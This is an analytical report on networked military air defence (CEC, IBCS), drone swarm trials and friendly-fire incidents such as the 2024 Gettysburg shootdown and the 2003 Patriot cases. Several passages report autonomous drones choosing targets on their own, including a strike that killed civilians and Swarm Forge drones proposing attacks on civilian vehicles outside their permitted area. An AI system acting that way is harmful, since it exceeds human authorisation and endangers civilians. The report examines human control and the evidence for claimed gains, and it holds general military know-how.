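Each firing followed the same steps. A search radar on the mountain found the drone, and CEC passed the readings to the cruiser Lake Erie. Both sites independently built the same track. When the ship ordered the engagement, CEC automatically directed a more accurate fire-control radar on the mountain towards the drone. The ship launched an SM-2 and steered it using data from the mountain. In the last seconds, the fire-control radar illuminated the drone and the missile homed on the reflection. The Navy called this "forward pass".

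All three firings succeeded, and the first missile hit its drone directly. No ship had previously intercepted a low-altitude target beyond its own horizon.

The third firing almost failed. When the ship first ordered the engagement, the fire-control radar couldn't pick up the drone, because reflections from the sea weakened its echo at that distance. CEC alerted the crew that it had no data accurate enough for a shot, and that warning is at least as useful a result as the three hits. The operator repeated the order a little later, after the drone had left the area where its echo was weak, and the firing succeeded.

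Further exercises added two more cruisers, the P-3 and units from the other US services. Two cruisers fired at two drones using a third cruiser's radar, and one cruiser hit two drones with data from another. Zinger and Krill count five successful firings on remote data in these exercises but don't say how many the crews attempted. In another scenario, twelve fighters flew mock combat while aircraft jammed the radars, and CEC kept the tracks and identities intact throughout.

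Mountain Top showed that separate systems can guide one missile together. It was a weaker test of how they would perform in war. Engineers had prepared for two and a half years, modified the missile to cope with reflections from the sea, and tried out the radars and the missile's seeker on each planned flight path. The targets were subsonic drones on known routes. The test also used a mountain site in place of an aircraft, which would move, run low on fuel and have to stay out of an enemy's range.

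### Automatic steps and human orders

The trials give a fairly clear division of labour between CEC's software and the crews.

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network | Finds other units, sets the timetable, routes around failures | Start and stop it |
| Tracking | Combines all the measurements | Can check which sensors contribute |
| Identification | Applies the same rules on every ship | Write and enter the rules |
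| Cueing | Directs a radar towards a reported target | Set the criteria for a threat |
| Avoiding duplicate shots | Takes a target out of one ship's immediate queue once another has ordered an engagement | Turn the feature on |
| Engaging | Supplies data for guiding the missile | Order the engagement |

APL also planned for the software to recommend which ship should fire, based on which had the best chance of a hit. Zinger and Krill still described this as a future function in 1997.

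An order on one ship can set off automatic actions on another. When the firing cruiser ordered the first remote engagement in 1994, the other cruiser's radar immediately began to update its track of the target more often. APL describes a remote engagement as essentially transparent to operators, who work much as they would with their own radar. That saves time, but operators can easily overlook that the data came from elsewhere. To check the source, an officer has to open the CEC display.

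Crews ordered each engagement in these trials. CEC supplies the data for a shot, but whether a person must approve the shot depends on the ship's combat system and how the crew has set it.

### What independent testers have found

Developers usually test whether a system can work, while operational testers check whether ordinary crews can use it in realistic conditions. Operational testers judge separately whether the system does its job ("effective") and whether it is reliable and easy enough to maintain ("suitable"). The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) reports that the service's operational testers found an early airborne version of CEC, on the E-2C, effective but not suitable. The Navy responded to the reliability problems by replacing four components with one new processor.

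The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests and reports to Congress. Its recent reports cover upgraded versions of CEC on Aegis cruisers and destroyers, Zumwalt-class destroyers and the carrier Gerald R. Ford. In its review for fiscal year 2023, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, DOT&E judged a test on Aegis ships inadequate. The Navy had carried out only some of the planned tracking and firing events because of problems with missile supply and the reliability of a radar aircraft. DOT&E also found that a cyber test of a Zumwalt destroyer had not examined the ship's CEC closely enough.

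The next test, in December 2023, was meant to show how well a Zumwalt destroyer exchanged data with other CEC units. One of those units broke down, so the test missed a main objective, according to DOT&E's review for 2024. DOT&E has completed a cyber assessment of the Zumwalt version, but the result is classified.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes further interruptions to testing. In March 2025 the cruiser Chosin and the destroyer Mustin tracked targets together, but mechanical and electrical problems aboard Chosin cut the test short. Maintenance and competing demands on the fleet prevented the planned tests on the Ford. DOT&E again concluded that it had too little data to judge whether CEC was effective or suitable on any of the three kinds of ship. Over the three reports, the Navy kept changing the fiscal year in which it expected to finish this testing.

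| Report | Aegis ships | Zumwalt class | Gerald R. Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2025 |
| 2025 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |

This record doesn't show that CEC doesn't work, because most of the problems came from engines, missile supplies and schedules, and the missing verdicts concern particular upgrades. The Navy has used CEC for decades, and the Department of Defense (2023) lists versions for sale to Australia and Japan. But the 1990s trials can't replace the missing tests, because the ships' combat systems and the threats have changed since then.

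The interruptions also show a difficulty peculiar to cooperative systems, which can be tested only when several platforms are ready at once. If a test needs four platforms and each is ready 90% of the time, all four are ready only 66% of the time. In service, the network can keep running with whichever platforms are working, though with fewer sensors. The network also depends on the equipment it connects. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports continuing concerns about the reliability and software stability of the Aegis display system and of the SPY-1 radar, the main source of CEC data on Aegis ships.

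Staff cuts since May 2025 limit how widely and deeply the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, can oversee weapons programmes, according to a Government Accountability Office audit covered in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). DOT&E has also removed links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group that keeps copies online, which will make it harder for outsiders to compare new findings with old ones.

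### The Army's Integrated Battle Command System

The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which Northrop Grumman developed, does a similar job on land. It joins separate radars and launchers, whereas CEC joins ships that each have their own sensors and, in most cases, weapons. IBCS is therefore closer to the example base with its mast radar and two launchers. Interface kits connect Patriot radars, Patriot launchers and Sentinel surveillance radars to one network, and relay stations extend it over longer distances. The Army has since added a newer radar, LTAMDS, and a shorter-range launcher, IFPC.

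Every CEC ship has its own processor for the whole picture, whereas IBCS does most of its processing in command shelters called engagement operations centres. Soldiers there monitor the picture and direct the sensors and the engagement of targets. The published descriptions of IBCS don't explain its operation step by step, as those of CEC do, so it is harder to tell how much the software does before a soldier gives an order.

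Northrop Grumman reports an unbroken series of successful flight tests for its Integrated Battle Command System. *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (ASDNews, 2025) reports 32 successes in 32 tests since 2015. The company's July 2026 release, *Tested and Trusted* (WebWire), reports the 34th success in a row, in a test that included both LTAMDS and IFPC.

If those had been 34 independent trials of one unchanging system, they would support a success rate of at least about 92%, with 95% confidence. But the hardware and software changed over those eleven years, and the count comes from the manufacturer. Flight tests also involve few targets, so they can't show how the system would sort and assign dozens of threats arriving together. In October 2025, for example, soldiers used IBCS to intercept two manoeuvring cruise missiles, according to the Army's account in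 Sherman (2025), *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*.

To test that, the Army connects real IBCS equipment to a simulated attack. These tests have gone less smoothly than the flights. Problems with the simulation delayed the start of a major operational test until June 2025, and DOT&E reported in March 2026 that the programme had not fully solved them. Some of the simulated tests needed repeating, which delayed DOT&E's assessment. The Army release *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, published on DVIDS, called the October flight the "culmination" of the testing, but DOT&E's schedule continued into 2026.

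The public may learn little from the verdict in any case. The Army finished the first full operational test of IBCS in October 2022, but DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* reports that the office has classified its evaluation and plans to classify the next one too. The independent testers have mostly reported that they lack data on CEC. They have at least one full evaluation of IBCS, but outsiders can't compare it with the manufacturer's record.

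Poland was the first foreign customer for Northrop Grumman's battle command system. Judson (2023), in *Northrop’s battle command system for Poland primes production pump*, reported that the company was sending Poland relay equipment while preparing for full production for the US Army. By late 2025 the company had reported deliveries of production hardware to Europe and the Indo-Pacific. These orders show that armies want the system, but not how well it performs under attack.

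That evidence could eventually come from the Middle East. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* calls the fighting there part of the largest air and missile defence fight in US history. Large numbers of intercepts would not be enough to judge IBCS, because Patriot batteries can also fight without it. A useful record would identify which units had IBCS, which engagements used another unit's radar, and how often the network failed or misidentified an aircraft.

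## What do today's drone teams decide for themselves, and what have they been shown to gain?

The air defence networks of the US Navy and Army link a fairly small number of expensive machines. Small drones are cheap enough to fly in groups and to lose, and armed forces and companies are now trying to make them share data and divide work too. In most of the cases made public in 2025 and 2026, a person still chooses or confirms the target, while software flies the drones and sometimes decides which drone does what. It is hard to tell whether such teams outperform the same number of drones working separately, because most of the evidence comes from companies that sell the software.

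### What the operator does and what the software does

Auterion makes software and onboard computers for drones. A Bloomberg journalist watched the company fly five quadcopters at a working tank on a farm in Maryland, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the August article. The drones took off and formed a V. The operator looked at the tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five patches of the image, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. Each drone then steered towards its own patch, and would have followed the tank if it had moved. The five covered the last 200 metres without further commands and hit the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives.

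The operator chose the target and the points on it that the drones would hit. The drones kept formation and steered themselves, but they divided the work only by each taking one of those points.

DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes an earlier trial with live explosives, held at Camp Blanding in Florida on 8 January, in which one drone guided three others to a column of inflatable tanks. According to Army Recognition, a single operator set the objectives and authorised the use of force, while Auterion's software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach. DefenseScoop asked a Pentagon official whether and how the drones had used AI, but the official did not specify.

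Swarmer, whose software Ukrainian forces use in combat, gives the machines a larger share of the planning. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, describe in *NATO Drones* an arrangement in which software uses each drone's location, payload and chance of survival to help determine which one should continue the mission. The operator then checks the information, confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, or about 110 a day. It is not clear from this figure how many of the missions involved more than one drone, or how many succeeded.

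The Swedish armed forces and the manufacturer Saab have shown a team of surveillance drones. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*, describes a video of ten quadcopters sending pictures to operators on the ground. The drones can carry different sensors and radios, and one operator can give tasks to one or more swarms, for instance from a mobile phone.

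Drones in a Pentagon competition called Swarm Forge propose targets themselves. In a June 2026 trial, they had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking civilian white Chevrolet pickups outside the area set for the operation, and the commanders refused. An official told Bloomberg that the drones had probably fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert. The official described people's role in these trials as "on the loop", but a commander who confirms each target is "in the loop".

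### Drones that choose their own targets

A few reports describe drones that selected a target without a person confirming it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports a successful strike by a Swedish drone that relied on a human-drawn map. A person can use such a map to limit where a drone may attack without choosing the target.

The other cases come from the war in Ukraine. In July 2026 a Russian drone reportedly selected and struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia by itself, killing three civilians. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is weak evidence of how the drone chose its target. Both this drone and the Swedish one seem to have acted alone rather than as part of a team.

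Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer on the Ukrainian side, that ten drones in a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers with onboard AI and attacked them. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the claim, and its official position is that it fields no such systems. If the drones also lost contact with each other, they could not have divided the targets by exchanging messages, so the test would not have shown them working as a team. A second Small Wars Journal article calls the test a one-off. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would need a person only at the last step.

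| System | Who chooses the target | Who divides the tasks | What the drones exchange | How many flew | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, Ukraine, since 2024 | Operator confirms it | Software helps pick the drone | Data over a shared link, no details | Not given | Developers, in Fink and Westlake |
| Saab, Sweden, January 2025 | No attack role | Operator gives tasks to whole swarms | Not given | 10 | Saab and the Swedish government, in Gosselin-Malo |
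| Auterion, Florida, January 2026 | Operator | A lead drone guides the others | Data over a common network, no details | 4 | Pentagon official, in DefenseScoop |
| Swarm Forge, June 2026 | Drones propose, commander confirms | Not given | Not given | Not given | Pentagon official, in InternetUA |
| Auterion, Maryland, August 2026 | Operator picks five aim points | In effect, the operator | Not given | 5 | Journalist at a company demonstration, in InternetUA |
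| Swedish strike drone, September 2026 | Drone, using a human-drawn map | No team | No team | 1 | Press report by Amir |

Reliable accounts of Chinese teams are harder to find. Israel reportedly used a drone swarm against Hamas in Gaza in 2021. DefenseScoop calls this the first known use of an authentic swarm but does not describe how the drones divided their work.

### How many of these are swarms?

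Sceptics object that many so-called swarms are only mass launches, such as Iran's drone attacks on Israel and Russia's on Ukraine. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that such a "rudimentary swarm" relies on its numbers to clutter radar screens and wear down the defence.

The table partly supports the sceptics. The column on what the drones exchange has the most gaps, and without that information an outsider can't tell a swarm from several drones under one operator. In Florida, the three followers may have adjusted to each other or only followed the leader. If they only followed, losing the leader would have left them without guidance until their own final approach. Even the engineers who ran one of the largest trials, described below, write that their "swarm" is more accurately a multi-robot system.

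Combat figures need the same care. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says drones with the company's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that hundreds of those strikes used software to help recognise the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment. The strikes are evidence that a drone can steer itself to a target in a war, but the drones flew singly, so the strikes don't show what a drone gains from teammates.

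Developers reply that one person can now direct several drones at once, whatever the group is called. After the Florida trial, Auterion quoted Meier as saying "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete". The company has since controlled two groups of 11 drones each. Lockheed Martin describes one of its demonstrations as a fully autonomous collaborative mission. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that the French company has begun flying several drones under a single operator. This only partly answers the objection, since an operator can direct many drones that don't cooperate with each other.

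### What the United States is planning

The Pentagon claims less in its own documents than in its announcements. In its request for proposals for Swarm Forge, quoted by DefenseScoop (2026), it admits that the country "lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use massed, coordinated, low-cost robots. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon wants packages of drones, software and tactics that are ready for operational units within 90 days and still work when communications are poor. Swarm Forge selected 27 participants for the competition. After the June trial, the official who spoke to Bloomberg said no single company could yet do everything required, so the Pentagon hopes to combine the work of several.

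The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme differs in seeking the coordinating software separately from the vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon opened a contest for such software on 13 January 2026. In November it announced that the programme had advanced, but it will publish the results only when the contest ends, so there is no public figure yet for how many vehicles one operator managed.

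The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the buying and operating of such machines closer together. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced it on 30 September. The Pentagon can't establish the command until Congress passes legislation. In the meantime, a team called Project Agincourt will test ways for military operators and companies to adapt equipment together.

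The US Air Force's request for drone swarms to guard bases is the closest match to the example base. Defense News (2026) describes a plan for cargo aircraft to carry drones, launch them in flight and deploy them around the airfields the aircraft use. Iranian strikes this year showed the need for such defenses when they destroyed or damaged American tankers and radar aircraft parked at bases in the Persian Gulf. Companies would have to show that a swarm can "autonomously monitor and defend a designated perimeter" with cameras and heat sensors. The swarm's software should also guide the drones from an airborne launch into a coordinated formation and then onto a monitoring route.

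Monitoring is the better-defined half of that task. Cameras on small drones could spot intruders near the fence, but a base also needs warning of missiles that are still tens of kilometres away. The Air Force is skipping the usual first phase, a feasibility study, because it says the private sector has already established the technical merit of coordinating drones with AI. That is a generous reading of the public evidence, much of which consists of company demonstrations.

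The Air Force is also buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Losey (2025), in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*, reported that Anduril planned to skip parts of the testing process by flying its version semi-autonomously from the start. The company had won the Air Force's contract by the summer of 2026, according to Novelly (2026), in *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*. Small Wars Journal says the programme aims for more autonomy in sensing and coordination while leaving the final decision to use force to people. The drones must be able to fly themselves to meet that aim, but this ability alone is not enough. To judge the pairing, the Air Force would have to compare what a pilot achieves with drones and with another crewed fighter.

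### Five claimed gains and the evidence for them

Developers and armed forces claim that drone teams respond faster, cover more ground, need fewer operators, resist jamming and cost less. The table groups the evidence for each claim by whether it comes from simulations, staged trials, combat reports or independent evaluations. Simulation results depend on how accurate the model is. A staged trial can prove that a system works, but usually under conditions that suit it. Combat reports cover real conditions, but a company or army with an interest in the outcome may leave out failures. Independent evaluators don't have that interest. A dash marks a gap in the public evidence.

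| Claimed gain | Simulation or calculation | Staged trial | Combat report by an interested party | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster response | – | Teams completed tasks, no comparison of times | Claimed without figures | – |
| Wider coverage | Five drones detected more than one | Robots divided an area, no figures | – | – |
| Fewer operators | – | One operator with up to 174 robots, plus a support team | Claimed without figures | University researchers measured workload |
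| Resistance to jamming | Lost messages made teams less efficient | Aircraft flew with radio and GPS off | Many missions flown under jamming | – |
| Lower cost | Coordination avoids duplicate shots | – | – | – |

### Faster response

A team can save time when one person would otherwise have to instruct each drone in turn. Suppose the base's operator needs 15 seconds to give a drone its orders. Instructing twenty drones separately would take five minutes, longer than the base's warning of a low-flying missile, while a single order to the whole group would take 15 seconds. But if each drone then proposes a target, and the operator spends 15 seconds checking each one, the checks alone take five minutes. The time saved therefore depends largely on whether people approve targets one at a time, in groups or not at all.

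Claims about speed are often linked to Project Convergence, the US Army's yearly experiment in connecting sensors to weapons, but they are hard to trace to a measurement. Breaking Defense's *Robotic vehicles, drones coordinate recon at Army’s Project Convergence 21* (2021) describes the 2021 exercise in Arizona but gives no times. Software called Firestorm used data from drones and other sensors to recommend to a human operator which weapon should fire. In another scenario, soldiers used a small drone to find an enemy vehicle, realised their own weapons could not destroy it, and sent its location over the network to a friendly tank.

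An Army officer said that in 2020 individual platforms had mostly found and engaged targets by themselves, while in 2021 the whole formation shared the data. The platforms were better connected, which may well have saved time. To show that it did, the Army would have to publish when timing began and ended, how long crews took to do the same job by voice radio, and whether anyone had told the crews roughly where the target was.

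TechSpot describes a more recent test by the company Scout AI, in which AI software on an off-road vehicle drove it into position, sent out drones and directed them to an unarmed truck. A drone then detonated its charge without real-time human intervention. The run took minutes, but no human crew attempted the same task for comparison, so the test shows that the software can complete the sequence but not how much time it saves.

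### Wider coverage

The 2021 exercise is better evidence that machines can divide a search. A year earlier, the Army had given its robotic vehicles a list of points to drive to. This time it gave four ground robots an area to search, and they decided how to cover it and how to report what they found. They coordinated with four quadcopters, and one machine could send others a request to check a sighting from a different angle. The area they covered and the share of sightings they got right are not public. Off-road driving was still difficult, partly because the Army avoids laser scanners that an enemy could detect.

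The clearest result comes from the UAV3D simulation, where five drones doubled the detection score, but the gain may come from having five cameras rather than from cooperation. To isolate the effect of cooperation, a test would have to compare them with five drones that each report separately.

Checking a sighting from several angles helps only if the drones make different mistakes. If one drone wrongly reports a tank in 5% of cases and a second makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases. But drones that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes. If three drones have all learned to associate white pickups with the enemy, they may confirm each other's error when they look at a white Chevrolet.

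Short flight times also limit coverage. Gosselin-Malo notes that the small drones in most swarms can fly for only about 30 minutes. A crew would have to launch 480 flights a day to keep ten of them over a base day and night, even if the drones reached their posts instantly. Automatic ground stations can do some of this work. One such station, a trailer tested with a large group of robots in 2021, stored and charged drones and launched them from two pads on its roof. It suited steady patrols of a few drones but became congested when many had to launch at once, as they would in a sudden attack.

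### Fewer operators

The largest ratios of robots to operators come from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to use this programme to give small infantry units up to 250 air and ground robots for use in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last of the programme's six field experiments, held at Fort Campbell that November. Before the experiment, Janes reported that Northrop Grumman and Raytheon would each try to have one operator control more than 200 robots.

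Both fell short of that but still far exceeded the usual military practice of at most one drone per operator. Raytheon's operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNet's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, who built Northrop Grumman's system, reports 174 real machines for that system, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

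Taranta and colleagues report that the operator worked with a commander, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, a field operations officer, eight or nine support staff and a network engineer from another company. Including the operator, that makes 13 or 14 people, or about 12 to 13 robots per person. Some were there to keep the experiment safe, and an army would not need them all. But everyone in the main roles was an expert on the system, so the trial didn't show what an ordinary soldier could manage after a normal training course.

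The robots also had an easier job of identification than they would in a war. Nearly two thousand printed codes stood for people, bombs and other objects around a mock town about 300 metres across. A robot could read an outer code from a distance to get a general category, such as "person", but had to move closer to read an inner code showing whether the person was hostile, friendly or neither. In a war, people can hide weapons and objects can look alike, and the June 2026 trial showed how easily drones can mistake one kind of pickup for another. The team did have to cope with losses, because Bluetooth transmitters next to some codes could disable a robot that came too close.

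A simple formula shows how one operator can handle so many robots. Taranta and colleagues cite a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

One operator can handle (NT + IT)/IT robots, where IT is the time the operator needs to deal with one robot and NT is the time the robot can then go without attention before its performance drops too far. If each robot needs 10 seconds and can then work alone for five minutes, one operator can handle (300 + 10)/10 = 31 robots. To handle 174 individually, the operator would have to be able to ignore each one for almost 29 minutes. If the operator instead gives orders to 12 groups as though each were a single robot, 110 seconds is enough. Raytheon's team worked this way. In Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, Shane Clark, one of the team's engineers, said the operator dealt with the robots collectively and not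 as individuals. Grouping helps less when individual robots get stuck or report something ambiguous, because each then needs separate attention.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the strain on swarm commanders. The commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, according to The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*. In the final exercise they also wore sensors, and an algorithm estimated their workload from the readings. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the estimate crossed the overload threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time", and that the commander still completed the missions.

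These are the best measurements behind any of the five claims, although the researchers took them within DARPA's programme rather than for an independent test office. They support the idea that one person can run a large search for several hours. They are less reassuring for air defence, because a few minutes of overload would hardly matter in a three-and-a-half-hour mission like Northrop Grumman's but could last as long as the base's entire warning of a missile.

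### Resistance to jamming

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, so it can do more harm to a team that depends on messages than to a lone drone that already has its orders. Ordinary surroundings can also disrupt communication. Taranta and colleagues report that the other OFFSET team connected its robots through fixed access points. In a built-up area, some robots couldn't maintain that connection, so they couldn't exchange messages even with their neighbours and were more likely to collide. Northrop Grumman's own first network couldn't handle large numbers of robots. Its replacement, a mesh, let robots communicate directly or relay messages for each other. A partner company added a bidding system that let a robot out of contact with the operator take on tasks relayed by other robots.

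In an article reposted on MEXC, Meier makes the developers' main argument that messages between neighbouring drones are much harder to jam than messages from a distant operator. Physics supports this, because a signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If an operator ten kilometres away and a neighbouring drone 50 metres away transmit with equal power, the neighbour's signal arrives (10,000/50)² = 40,000 times stronger, and a jammer needs that much more power to drown it out. This advantage shrinks as the drones spread out to watch a wider area. At one kilometre apart, the neighbour's signal is only 100 times stronger than the operator's.

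Meier also says that if all communication fails, each drone will still try to hit its target. This gives the attacker an advantage over using a remotely piloted drone, which may be lost without its link. But the drones then work separately, so jamming can end their cooperation without stopping the strike. The same article describes a safety system that lets the operator arm and disarm the whole group at will, which presumably also needs a working link. A surveillance drone that loses its link can keep filming, but the base receives nothing until the drone returns.

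Aircraft can prepare for such gaps. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising groups of aircraft, describes CODE, an earlier DARPA programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some trials took place with both communications and GPS unavailable. These trials show that a team can continue a planned mission without contact for a time, but not how well it would adapt if the enemy did something unexpected.

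Fink and Westlake report that many of Swarmer's combat missions took place under persistent jamming and without satellite navigation. They don't say how often the drones kept their links to each other, or how the missions with working links compared with the rest. They also warn that once communications begin to fail, operators may have little chance to correct bad information about a target, and autonomy can then make the consequences arrive faster. A person working for another company in Swarm Forge told Bloomberg that even getting the radios to work properly could be difficult.

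### Lower cost

Most arguments about cost concern cheap drones rather than cooperating ones. Scientific American puts the price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, while a missile with a similar range can cost more than $1 million. An attacker could buy 20 to 50 Shaheds for the price of one such missile, whether or not the drones communicate with each other.

Drones that cooperate cost more because each needs a suitable radio and a computer that can run the software. The Pentagon official described fitting enough computing power into combat drones as a continuing problem. If this equipment raises the price of each drone by 25%, the team has to do the same job with 20% fewer drones to break even. A full comparison would also include the cost of the crew, charging stations and spare drones.

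Coordination could justify its extra cost by making better use of each drone. In the earlier example, three coordinated interceptors let through 0.9 of three threats on average. When each interceptor chooses a threat at random, four let through 1.04 and five let through 0.79. Coordination would be worth buying if it added less than a third to the price of each interceptor, though random choice is a weak baseline. None of the public trials has compared a team's full cost with that of separate drones doing the same job.

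## Why do networked defences still fire on their own side?

A network of radars can track an aircraft accurately, but proof that the aircraft is friendly comes mostly from signals its own equipment sends, either to answer a query or to report in. In December 2024 an American cruiser equipped to receive both kinds of signal shot down an American fighter. Patriot missile batteries made similar mistakes in 2003, when they had far weaker links to other units and relied more on software to identify aircraft.

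### The Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the cruiser had the latest version of the Aegis combat system. On 21 December the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The aircraft were coming back to land on the carrier when the Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at one F/A-18 and, about a minute later, a second missile at another.

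The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile hit. The second crew used their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship also picked out a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length from the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025 with many passages blacked out.

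Two systems should have marked the jets as friendly. One was Link 16, which aircraft use to report their position and identity automatically. The link had been dropping out for weeks. That night it was down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 GMT, according to the timeline in Marine Corps Times. The shots came at 23:25 and 23:26, so that outage alone can't explain them, but investigators also listed a problem with the aircraft's self-reports among the ship's faults.

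The other system was IFF, which sailors told investigators failed often. Old replies stayed on the screen, encrypted replies did not appear, and replies did not correlate with the shared tracks from CEC, the ships' radar network. An IFF reply, like a radar reading, has to be matched to a track. If the match fails, the display may not show the reply with the right symbol, even when the ship is tracking the aircraft accurately and the aircraft has answered correctly.

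The sailors on duty did not know about the fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the combat information centre, the room where a warship's crew directs the fighting, while the jets were returning. The jets appeared on the new shift's screens as unknown contacts. People aboard the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

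The crew had reason to have doubts. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not helped to plan that night's attack. When some of the strike aircraft received new orders to defend the ships, the captain was surprised enough to call his superiors. The investigation concluded that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent".

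Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a broader finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. After the first shot, for example, a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly symbols on an object the ships had labelled a cruise missile. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the staff's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, although he had only about a minute to do so.

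The Navy's announcement, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. The announcement does not mention the equipment, but the investigation itself records both the human failures and the equipment faults. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF fault existed "across the board", not just on the Gettysburg. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software.

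Press accounts say that the jets appeared as "unknown" on the display and that the crew mistook them for cruise missiles, but they do not explain how much the software and the crew each contributed to that mistake.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The software's part is clearer with Patriot. MIT Technology Review describes how its computers classify each object the radar tracks and display the result as an icon. During the invasion of Iraq, the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

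On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery's crew. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the software had applied its criteria as written and that the crew that fired had followed their rules of engagement. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had.

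The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked the IFF before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the flight. The crew believed it was working, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for returning with a broken IFF. The battery could not try the second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States, so it contacted headquarters through another battery's radio.

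In April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a *Washington Post* report preserved by the AI Incident Database. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed all three incidents. It judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, because the batteries engaged all nine that threatened their assigned areas and destroyed at least eight. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Yet if we count those two with the nine missiles, friendly aircraft were two of the eleven targets. When almost everything in the sky is friendly,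 even a very low error rate can make a large share of the shots wrong.

The board found three weaknesses. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the will to fix it. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army trained crews to trust the software, an approach that suits a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Finally, Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a picture of the airspace. The board thought the forces were "a long way" from routinely exchanging and matching tracks, which people assumed such systems did.

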